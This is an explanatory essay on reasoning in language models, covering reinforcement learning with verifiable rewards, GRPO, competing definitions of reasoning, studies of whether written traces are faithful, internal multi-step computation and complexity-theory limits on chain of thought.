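# Reasoning in language models and the reinforcement learning that may produce it

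## Background: language models, reasoning traces and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a program that predicts how a passage of text will continue. Such programs can also solve mathematics problems, write software and plan a series of actions. They do better at hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. The systems best known for working this way, which companies market as "reasoning models", went through an extra phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether the reasoning ability and this training are one thing, though people often speak of them that way because both reached the public in the same products.

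### Predicting and sampling text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To generate text, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. For each question, a model has a distribution of possible answers, some common and some very rare.

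A setting called temperature controls how much the chosen tokens vary. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at temperature 1. The probabilities become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent at temperature 0.5, and roughly 47, 33 and 19 percent at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

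Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use a small invented problem to show what intermediate steps do. John is twice as old as Mary, and Mary will be 10 in three years. How old is John now? A model that answers at once might print 20, which Xiao and Zhu put down to an association between "twice" and "10". A model that writes steps might instead produce this:

> Mary is 10 − 3 = 7 years old now. John is 2 × 7 = 14.

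The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model produces it one token at a time, like any other text. Once the 7 is part of the text, the model can use it to predict John's age and no longer has to predict 14 directly from the question.

### From base model to finished product

Developers train a model in stages. In the first and by far the largest, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, which can look odd to anyone used to a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor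 of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models supplied the name, but only Tülu 3 responded as if the prompt were a question.

Mid-training follows pre-training and continues next-token prediction on a smaller, better selection of data. This data now often includes worked solutions and reasoning traces, so a recent base model may have been trained on a lot of written reasoning before any reinforcement learning.

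Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. Developers call this distillation when another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the examples. Many training recipes then tune the model to human preferences. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answers people like, and its ratings are used to train the first. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems usually comes last.

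The sequence of training stages varies. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model discussed below, went through fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of each. By Lambert's figures, R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to pre-train the underlying model. That proportion has since grown. Several 2026 recipes use reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, then distil them all into one. Finished models therefore seldom have clear before-and-after versions that would show what reinforcement learning added.

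### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The name comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, the report on the model family just mentioned. They kept the machinery of RLHF and swapped the learned model of human preferences for a short program that checks the answer. They called the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and in discussions of reasoning models plain "RL" now generally means this. One round goes as follows:

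1. Take a problem with a checkable answer and sample several attempts from the current model.
2. Run the checker on each attempt. For mathematics it extracts the final number and compares it with the reference answer; for code it runs a set of tests.
3. Adjust the model's parameters so that the tokens in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed attempts less so.
4. Repeat with the adjusted model, coming back to the same problems many times.

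Fine-tuning usually passes over its examples once or twice. RLVR, Lambert writes, can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems.

*Tülu 3* used a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, minus a penalty that grew as the model's probabilities moved further from their starting values. The penalty helps prevent the model from getting worse at everything else as it improves on the checked problems.

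The checker in this arrangement evaluates only the final answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalizes this by setting the reward to zero at every token except the last, and attributes to it the well-known difficulty of identifying which steps earned the reward. If a trace contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the rest. When nine correct steps are followed by an error that makes the answer wrong, all ten steps count as failure. Useful steps can gain an advantage only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the successful ones.

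Step 3 needs a rule for how strongly to push each attempt up or down, and a common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the company that later made R1. An older method, PPO, trains an additional model of about the same size to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO drops that model and compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

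advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Say the model makes eight attempts, of which two are right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token of an attempt receives that attempt's number. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive numbers and lowers the others, within a limit on how far a token's probability can usefully move in one update. The push depends a good deal on how hard the question is for the model at that moment:

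| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

When one attempt succeeds and seven fail, training strongly reinforces the success. Questions that the model always fails or always solves contribute nothing. Lambert reports that many developers therefore select problems before training, keeping those that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

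The algorithm alone can't tell us whether RL adds something new or brings out something already in the model. It can only reinforce answers the model has already produced, which suggests that RL brings out what is already there. But each round samples from a model that earlier rounds have changed. After a few hundred updates, an approach that the base model would practically never have tried may become likely enough to be sampled, and training can then reinforce it.

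GRPO and verifiable rewards were also separate at first. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, drawing 64 attempts per question, while Lambert and colleagues used a checker with PPO. The combination has since become a standard research set-up. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines GRPO with a reward of 1 when the checker judges the answer equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise, as in the group of eight above.

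### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Written reasoning in language models is older than RLVR. In 2021, researchers at Google trained models to work through calculations in a "scratchpad" before giving the result. Chain-of-thought prompting followed in 2022 and needed no training. A few worked examples in the prompt, or just a request to think step by step, got existing models to write out their steps and solve more problems. Xiao and Zhu take this as a sign that the models had reasoning abilities that nobody had yet activated. Lambert lists several projects from 2022 and 2023 that already rewarded models for right answers, beginning with STaR, the "self-taught reasoner". These projects were smaller in scale than the later training, and some gave up general performance to gain in mathematics or code.

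In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that wrote long traces before answering, which OpenAI attributed to large-scale reinforcement learning. In November, *Tülu 3* published its full recipe and reported much smaller effects. In its 8-billion-parameter model, the RLVR stage raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3 to 87.6, and the average over all benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.8. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K score stayed at 93.5. The industry soon reorganised around the method, which these results alone would not have suggested.

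In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 with its weights and a description of its training, including a version trained with RL directly from the base model. Other laboratories soon developed their own training methods, and researchers began to argue seriously about what the training does.

Its central observation was a year old by then. *DeepSeekMath* had found that reinforcement learning (RL) improved its model's score when the model answered each question many times and the most frequent answer counted. RL made no difference when a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, a measure known as pass@k. The paper concluded that RL had made right answers more frequent among those the model already gave, and did not seem to have improved its "fundamental capabilities". It added that this might not hold generally, because the training had reused questions from the fine-tuning stage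 and sampled answers in the simplest way.

Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) trace the argument from there to a systematic study by Yue and others in 2025, which found the same pattern in other models. One camp holds that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths, and that RLVR only makes sampling them more efficient and may lose some. Wen and colleagues hold that rewarding correct answers indirectly favours correct reasoning, which improves the traces.

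### What the label "reasoning model" names

Xiao and Zhu define reasoning in a language model as the ability to generate a coherent sequence of intermediate steps that leads to an answer. This definition doesn't mention training, and a base model with a good prompt can meet it. But when they describe the path from ordinary models to reasoning models, the last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), with o1 and R1 as the examples. Lambert goes further and describes reasoning models by how developers make them. The core step is either a large RL run or large-scale fine-tuning on the outputs of a model that has been through such a run.

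For some months after September 2024, the systems that reasoned conspicuously well were the ones trained with heavy RL, so the term "reasoning model" came to imply both. The term has since loosened again. Lambert's list of notable reasoning models from 2025 includes K2-V2, which had only supervised fine-tuning after pre-training.

The label's third meaning refers to these models' habit of deliberating in text before they answer. In Lambert's example, DeepSeek's ordinary V3 model is asked for a short poem about a goldfish and simply writes one. R1 first writes several paragraphs about imagery, movement and rhyme, and then the poem, although the task hardly requires deliberation.

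### Ability, usual behaviour and training

What a model can do, what it usually does and how its developers trained it are separate questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model is given the age problem 100 times. With no special prompt, it answers 14 only five times. When asked to work step by step, it answers 14 seventy times. After RL, it answers 14 ninety-eight times without being asked to work step by step. Training clearly changed the model's usual behaviour, but it is much less clear that training supplied the ability, since a one-line request had already raised the score to 70. Bringing out an ability that a model already has, through a prompt, a sampling method or light training, is called elicitation.

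Lambert long favoured the elicitation view, that all training after the base model draws out abilities the model already has. Part of the evidence was OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its makers revised only the later stages of training. This shows that performance can change substantially with nearly the same pre-training, but not that the ability was already there, because the revised stages may have taught it. Lambert now expects the view to hold only for lighter training recipes, not for frontier models trained with a lot of RL.

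Most of the later disputes come from confusing two of the three questions. Critics of language models have often taken a wrong answer to a plain question as proof that the model lacks an ability, when it is evidence about the model's usual behaviour. Enthusiasts for RL see an RL-trained model reason well and credit the training with the whole ability, without checking what the base model does under a better prompt. Long, careful traces don't show that a model was itself trained with RL, since a distilled model can also write them.

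## What counts as reasoning

Whether a language model reasons depends partly on how reasoning is defined, and researchers use the word in at least three ways. Some judge only by results and say a model reasons if it solves new problems that take several steps. Others require that the steps be valid and that the answer depend on them. Still others require that the model's internal computation form intermediate results and use them. Each definition calls for a different test, and the same output can pass one test and fail another.

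### Results, process and mechanism

Most researchers judge reasoning by results. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) gives a practical reason, which is that the models remain largely black boxes, so people assess them by their outputs on carefully designed tasks. The test is a set of problems that need more than one step and that the model hasn't seen. A single success is weak evidence, because a model can do well on a task and then fail after a minor change to it. The survey treats this as a failure in its own right, so a good test also varies the names, numbers and wording. Making sure that the problems are new is hard, because few developers publish their training data and a model may have seen a close variant of almost any textbook question.

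A definition by process concerns the written steps. For example, Xiao and Zhu define reasoning as a coherent sequence of intermediate steps that leads to an answer. Stricter versions also require the steps to be valid and faithful, two properties that people often confuse. Steps are valid if each one follows from the problem and the steps before it, which a person or a program can check. They are faithful if the model really reached its answer through them. Testing this requires an intervention, such as deleting a step to see whether the answer changes. A model can write a valid proof for an answer it had already settled on, in which case the proof is unfaithful. A faithful trace can also be invalid, as when an early mistake leads the model to a wrong answer.

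The definition by mechanism requires a model to form an intermediate result somewhere in its computation and use it to get the answer. A model produces each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and researchers call one trip through the stack a forward pass. The model may write the intermediate result down and read it back on a later forward pass, but it doesn't have to. Researchers test for reasoning in this sense by looking for the intermediate result among the model's internal numbers, then altering it to see whether the answer changes to match. Finding it isn't enough, because a model can represent a fact without using it. The test requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

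### One problem, judged three ways

In the earlier age problem, John is twice as old as Mary, and Mary will be 10 in three years, so John is 14. Here are four invented outputs.

| What the model writes | By result | By process | By mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary is 10 − 3 = 7. John is 2 × 7 = 14. | Reasoning | Reasoning, if the answer depends on the 7 | Reasoning, if the model uses the 7 |
| Mary is 10 − 3 = 8. John is 2 × 8 = 14. | Reasoning | Not reasoning | Depends on what happened inside |
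| 14 | Reasoning | No steps to judge | Depends on what happened inside |
| The first solution, recalled whole from a web page | Not reasoning, since the problem isn't new | Valid steps, but the answer doesn't depend on them | Not reasoning |

The output with the 8 is the hardest to classify. Twice 8 is 16, so the written step doesn't lead to 14. Two slips may have cancelled out. The model may instead have worked out the 7 internally, written 8 because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token, and then doubled the 7. Or it may have associated puzzles like this one with 14. The output fails by process in all three cases, but by mechanism it passes if the model worked out the 7 internally, which nobody can tell from the text. A checker of the kind used in RL would give the output full marks.

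The definitions also differ on failures. A model that writes "Mary is 7, so John is 2 × 7 = 15" gets no credit if judged by its result, although it broke the problem down correctly and only got the multiplication wrong.

### Decomposition, search, planning and tool use

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 300 papers and concluded that reasoning in language models is a set of related behaviours rather than a single ability. Four of these behaviours matter most for the comparison with RL, and each can be imitated convincingly.

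Decomposition means replacing a problem with smaller ones whose answers combine to solve it. The age problem splits into Mary's present age and its double. If someone changes the 7 in the text to a 9, a model that is using the parts should then write 18. A numbered list of steps doesn't show that the model used them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a medical question about a man with bladder cancer who develops tinnitus after chemotherapy. Claude Opus wrote one step that led from the symptoms to the drug cisplatin and another on cisplatin's chemistry, then chose the right answer. It chose the same answer when the researchers deleted either step.

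Search means trying alternatives, judging them, and going back to try another when one fails. A model is searching if the alternatives really differ, its judgements are mostly right, and rejecting an alternative changes what it tries next. Words like "wait" and "alternatively" are poor evidence of search, because they are common in human writing and a model can reproduce them without rejecting anything.

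Planning means choosing a series of actions before taking them, so that later requirements shape earlier choices. A traveller who books the ferry first because it sails once a day, and fits the trains around it, is planning. The plan has to work when someone carries it out, and a new requirement on a later step should change the earlier steps it affects. Reusing a stock plan for a familiar task looks the same as planning until the task has an unusual constraint. Search is one way to find a plan, but following a simple rule or remembering an earlier plan may also work.

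Tool use means handing part of a problem to an outside program, such as a calculator or a search engine, and using the result. The evidence for it is a log showing that the call ran and an answer that changes when someone alters the returned result. A model can imitate tool use by writing "the calculator gives 391" without calling a calculator, or by making the call and ignoring the result. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tool calls from reasoning traces because a call must have a meaning outside the model. That makes tool use easier to verify than decomposition, search and planning, which can all take place in written text or inside the model, where no log records them.

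### The dispute over the word

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what language models do. Most definitions of reasoning amount to thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the text so far, up to some maximum length, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training fits those probabilities to a body of text but does not enforce logic. When the output looks logical, the model is reproducing regularities in its training data. Højer would call this "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

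Højer also proposes two conditions that researchers could measure. Rewording a text without changing its logic should hardly change the model's probabilities. And when a conclusion follows from the text by a logical rule, the model should give that conclusion a probability close to 1, whatever the wording:

> distance between P(next token | x) and P(next token | x reworded) ≤ ε
>
> P(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, whenever y follows from x

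The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Suppose a model has to answer the age problem in a single token, and it gives 14 a probability of 0.9 and 20 a probability of 0.1. If renaming John and Mary changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3, which is large for a change that doesn't affect the answer. With the new names, the probability of 14 is also 0.4 short of certainty, so δ must be at least 0.4.

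These are useful tests, but the argument against the word "reasoning" is weaker. A laptop running a proof checker fits the same formal description, since it also has finite memory and moves from state to state by fixed rules, yet the proof checker follows logic. The training objective also doesn't determine what a model learns in order to meet it. A model could predict the last line of a worked solution by solving the problem. People also fail the standard of strict invariance. Højer takes it from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who showed that people change their choices when the same options are worded differently.

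Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, defends the opposite view and defines reasoning by performance. A system is a general reasoner if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across a wide range of the domains in which people reason, such as causation, agency and mathematics, and does so by more than memorisation. Rothschild thinks large language models meet this definition and no other kind of AI does. He argues that the models can't be copying their replies, because there isn't enough text in the world to contain an answer to every prompt. Even a model that did reply with a stored passage would have to work out which passage fits, which is itself a hard inference. He adds that people already rely on the models to draw conclusions from situations that users describe. In one example, ChatGPT predicts that a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg will move towards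 the lower side.

Rothschild offers the toilet paper example as an illustration and not as data, which makes sense because plenty of texts describe things sliding off sloping surfaces. The definition is deliberately easy to meet. Writing in mid-2025, Rothschild granted that the models had trouble with careful logic, mathematics and long arguments. The more ambitious part of the paper explains why language models reasoned before other kinds of models did. Language leaves out most of the detail of a scene and keeps what matters for drawing conclusions. All of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, not much more than thirty seconds of very low-quality video.

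Højer's argument doesn't really count against this position, because Rothschild's definition doesn't require any particular mechanism. They disagree about whether good inference should be called reasoning when nothing in the system guarantees that the inference is logical.

Kambhampati and colleagues make a narrower argument, which is compatible with Rothschild's. They object to reading a trace as a record of thought, and deny that a reader can count on it to lead logically to the answer. They accept that intermediate text improves answers, do not object to research on how it helps the model, and leave aside whether models reason as people do. Some passages may read like reasoning, but perhaps only because the model learned from human writing. They suggest, speculatively, that the trace could instead be viewed as a learned addition to the prompt that raises the chance of a right answer whether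 or not it makes sense to anyone. They also see a practical danger, because in an experiment by members of the group, people who saw a trace or its summary became more likely to accept wrong answers.

### Is the written trace the reasoning?

The best evidence for Kambhampati's side comes from small models and mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, a study from the same group, used traces whose validity a program can check. They came from A*, a standard search algorithm. To get through a maze, A* keeps an open list of cells that it could explore next. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total on this formula, closes it and adds its neighbours to the list:

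> total = steps from the start + estimated steps to the goal

Each operation adds an entry to a log: "create" when a cell is added to the open list and "close" when a cell is explored. The researchers trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each followed by its log and a correct path. The model then wrote its own logs and paths for new mazes. A checker replayed each log and rejected it if it contained an invalid step, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that wasn't on the open list.

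For another model, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze had its own correct path but a well-formed record of a search through a different maze. They trained one more model on the correct paths without any logs. The table gives the percentage of new mazes for which each model found a working path.

| Training data | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
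| Paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct logs | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Shuffled logs | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The model trained on shuffled logs never wrote a valid log before a correct path, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct logs. Training on correct logs didn't ensure that right answers followed valid logs either. On familiar mazes, 97.7 percent of that model's right answers did, but in a separate run with fewer examples, the share fell to 51.8 percent on the longest problems. RL could make valid logs less common even as accuracy rose. After Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to a model trained on correct logs of cave-like mazes, the share of such mazes it solved rose from 56.2 percent to 89.1 percent, while the share of valid logs fell from 81.1 percent to 43.4 percent.

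A trace can help a great deal without being valid. The reason irrelevant logs help is still unclear. The researchers suspect that the model benefits from a consistent pattern, because accuracy dipped when they mixed correct and shuffled logs and recovered when they shuffled nearly all of them. The model with shuffled logs must have found its paths by some computation that the logs don't describe, so it may have been reasoning if we define reasoning by mechanism, though not if we define it by process.

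This finding may not apply directly to large models. The maze models were trained from scratch on one task, whereas a commercial model has been trained on many worked solutions in which the steps do lead to the answer. But the group found largely similar results when it fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a pre-trained model, on the same kinds of data.

Basu and Chakraborty had 16 large models write out steps on up to six tasks. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also showed the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it could recover the answer, which they call sufficiency. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, necessity was 93 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 1 percent for Kimi-K2.5. The researchers sort the results into three modes: genuine reasoning, where individual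 steps matter; scaffolding, where writing steps improves accuracy but no particular step matters; and decoration, where writing steps doesn't improve accuracy and no particular step matters.

A low figure doesn't prove that the model didn't use the steps. If "Mary is 10 − 3 = 7" is deleted from the age solution, "John is 2 × 7 = 14" still contains everything the model needs. Also, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show their models' raw traces, so the sentences the researchers deleted for those models must have come from text written for the user.

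Some of the most striking figures look like measurement errors. Kimi-K2.5 counts as a case of scaffolding because it scored 96 percent in mathematics with steps and 2 percent without. But without steps it also scored 3 percent at judging whether a film review was positive or negative, where guessing would get about half right. Basu and Chakraborty tried three stricter prompts to rule out a formatting problem and got 0 percent each time. A score that far below chance suggests that the model gave no usable answer, rather than that it couldn't work one out. The figures for OpenAI's o4-mini, the study's main example of genuine reasoning, raise the same suspicion. On the film reviews, a single sentence recovered its answer only 1.6 percent of the time, even though there were only two possible answers. If the study counted missing answers as changed ones, that would produce both this very low sufficiency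 and the very high necessity reported for the model.

Comparisons within one model are safer. Claude Opus had a necessity of 3 percent on invented reviews with a single telling cue and 35 percent on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. DeepSeek-V3.2's necessity rose from 8 to 28 percent. A model can depend very little on its written steps for an easy question and more for a harder one.

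### Steps that the model never writes

If models can do without some of their written steps, they may be taking those steps internally. The usual test is a two-hop question, which requires two facts in sequence. *MicroLens* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 34 layers, on such questions. One was about the country where a celebrity was born, and its answer was Canberra. The paper used lenses, tools that translate the model's internal state at a given layer into the words it favours there. At the question mark, before the model had written anything, one lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 onward and another from layer 27. "Australia" appeared only later, in the written reasoning. The model had therefore reached the answer before it wrote the intermediate step. This doesn't show that it went through Australia internally, though, since it might have linked the celebrity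 to Canberra directly.

Researchers at Anthropic had addressed that objection in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by changing the intermediate result. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found an internal representation of Texas. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas, so the model was using both reasoning and a shortcut.

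The same work found that the model planned ahead when writing rhyming verse. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model activated the word "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote that line to end with the word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The intended ending shaped the words before it, which is what planning requires, and none of this planning appeared in a trace.

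Current models can do much more than this without writing anything. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, measured this ability as a time horizon, which is the length of math problem, in minutes of human work, that a model solves half the time when it has to answer at once. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling every nine months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on competition problems, the UK AI Security Institute measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the rate Greenblatt found, the rise from 3.5 to 30.9 minutes would have taken about 28 months, but Astra came out just over eight months after his post. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate.

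Subramani suspected the same thing and tested it in a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, using questions written for the purpose. The interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer. One series of questions started from a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Each version identified the city differently.

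| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Probably nobody has published that question, so recall is a poor explanation for Astra's success. The decline from row to row also fits a model that must chain the facts together and can chain only a limited number in one pass. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, compared with two or three for Sol, but acknowledges that Astra may skip steps on some questions. The test was informal and used 24 prompts. It also shows that the half-hour figure is a poor guide to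 other kinds of problem, since Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions that Astra missed.

For many tasks the written steps remain essential. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested models that make a decision in one forward pass on 738 items from real tasks, and sorted the items by how many tokens another model needed to think them through. The one-pass models did nearly as well as they could on items that needed no written thinking. They made most of their errors on the rest, where those with 27 billion parameters got 62 to 70 percent right. Building a one-pass model on top of one trained to reason made no difference. One pair scored 87.2 and 87.4 percent, and both models in another pair scored 90.1 percent. The underlying model used what it had learned about reasoning only when it could write. There are also mathematical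 limits on what a model can compute in a single pass.

### A working definition

The trace, then, is sometimes where the work happens and sometimes not, which makes a definition by process too narrow. A definition by result fits most of the available evidence but lets in recall and lucky errors. The definition by mechanism comes closest to what people want to know, though researchers can seldom test it directly. From here on, "reasoning" has this meaning:

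A model reasons about a problem when it reaches its answer by forming intermediate results and using them, whether or not it writes them down. It has the ability to reason about a kind of problem when it can do this reliably on new cases, including ones with different names, numbers and wording.

Correct answers to new multi-step problems are evidence of reasoning in this sense, especially when the model is unlikely to have reached them through recall or a shortcut. A written trace adds to that evidence once someone has checked its steps and shown that the answer depends on them. A base model can meet the definition, while a product sold as a reasoning model can fail to meet it on a particular problem.

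## What theory says about written steps and about reward

A model can form some intermediate results without writing them down, but it has a limited number of layers in which to do so. Computer scientists have worked out what a model can't compute within this limit and how much more it can compute by writing down steps. Their results apply to both base models and RL-trained models. A separate line of theory covers how far reward can shift the probabilities of a model's answers.

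### Serial work in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can collect information from earlier positions, but only what the layer below has computed there. A model with 40 layers can therefore do at most 40 sequential rounds of this work before it produces a token. A longer question increases the amount of work done in parallel in each round, but not the number of rounds.

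Each token the model writes enters at the bottom of the stack, where the next pass can build on it. A trace of 1,000 tokens therefore allows up to 40,000 rounds in sequence. Each token carries only about 17 bits, since it is a choice among 100,000 possible tokens. The model can also use its internal states for earlier tokens, but each layer receives only states from the layer below, so this doesn't add rounds. A result from a late layer can reach the first layers only if the model writes it down.

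Five numbered cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges all five. A person can find the final order by writing down the new arrangement after every instruction. A model can do the same, and each line it writes depends only on the previous line and one instruction. Without writing, it has to process the whole list within its layers. It can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on, so that 1,000 instructions take ten rounds and a million take twenty. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays the same.

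Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a puzzle of this kind. Some models learned to give only the answer, and others to write the arrangement after every instruction. To check whether written steps help merely by giving a model more to learn from, a control group had to predict the same arrangements at the matching places in the question but couldn't read its predictions back. Only the models that wrote the steps solved the task well. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 percent, the same as guessing among five cups.

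### How much more a longer trace allows

The theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer. They use complexity classes, which are sets of problems that a given kind of machine can solve. The first three machines below are circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

| Class | What the machine has | Example |
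|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR and NOT gates in a fixed number of layers | Are all the bits 1? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote, so it can count | Multiplying two long numbers |
| NC¹ | Two-input gates, in layers that increase with the logarithm of the input's length | The cups |
| L | Working memory that grows with that logarithm, enough for a few bookmarks in the input | Do two-way streets connect two places? |
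| NL | The same memory, plus the power to guess right at every choice | The same question with one-way streets |
| P | Time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length | Solving linear equations |

Each class contains the ones above it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, sort transformers into these classes by the number of tokens they write before answering. Feng and others had already shown, as Merrill and Sabharwal recount, that a trace lets transformers solve one particular problem in modular arithmetic that they probably can't solve without it. The general result, for an input of length n and a trace of t tokens, is

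> TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written tokens. It includes every problem that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer with a tape, can solve in t steps. It excludes problems that need much more than t cells of memory, or that take a Turing machine more than roughly n² + t² steps, where n is the length of the input.

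| Tokens written | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | Among others, every task for a machine with a fixed number of states, such as tracking the cups |
| About n² | Among others, the one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof, each token represents one step of the Turing machine and records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer searches its trace for the last symbol written at the current tape position. Li and colleagues similarly have each token give the output of one gate in a circuit. They get a slightly larger class than P because they allow a different transformer for each input length.

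A trace hardly helps if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the logarithm is about 10. If the model has two choices for each of ten tokens, it can write only 1,024 different traces. A circuit can follow all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written, so the trace adds no depth. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a logarithmic trace doesn't take a transformer out of TC⁰, at least when the transformer stores numbers without an exponent. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help.

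### Unproved assumptions, and the results of 2026

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that a transformer's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. To show what transformers can do, they also alter the standard design slightly, so that attention is spread evenly over only the selected positions, no position attends to itself, and each layer can normalise part of its input separately. Their limits on what transformers can do hold without these changes.

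The more serious assumption is that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if the two classes turned out to be equal, some fixed-depth transformer could do it without writing anything. Li and colleagues prove a limit that doesn't need this assumption, for transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, as in real computers. Without a trace, these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰. AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, and they can't track the cups. The same kind of transformer can do both if it writes one token per instruction.

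Complexity theory changed enough in 2026 that the assumed differences between complexity classes need checking. In October, OpenAI proved that programs with logarithmic memory gain nothing from random choices, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). OpenAI then refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain logic puzzles. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes that result. The transformer theorems don't depend on either result. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gave no technique for separating the traditional classes.

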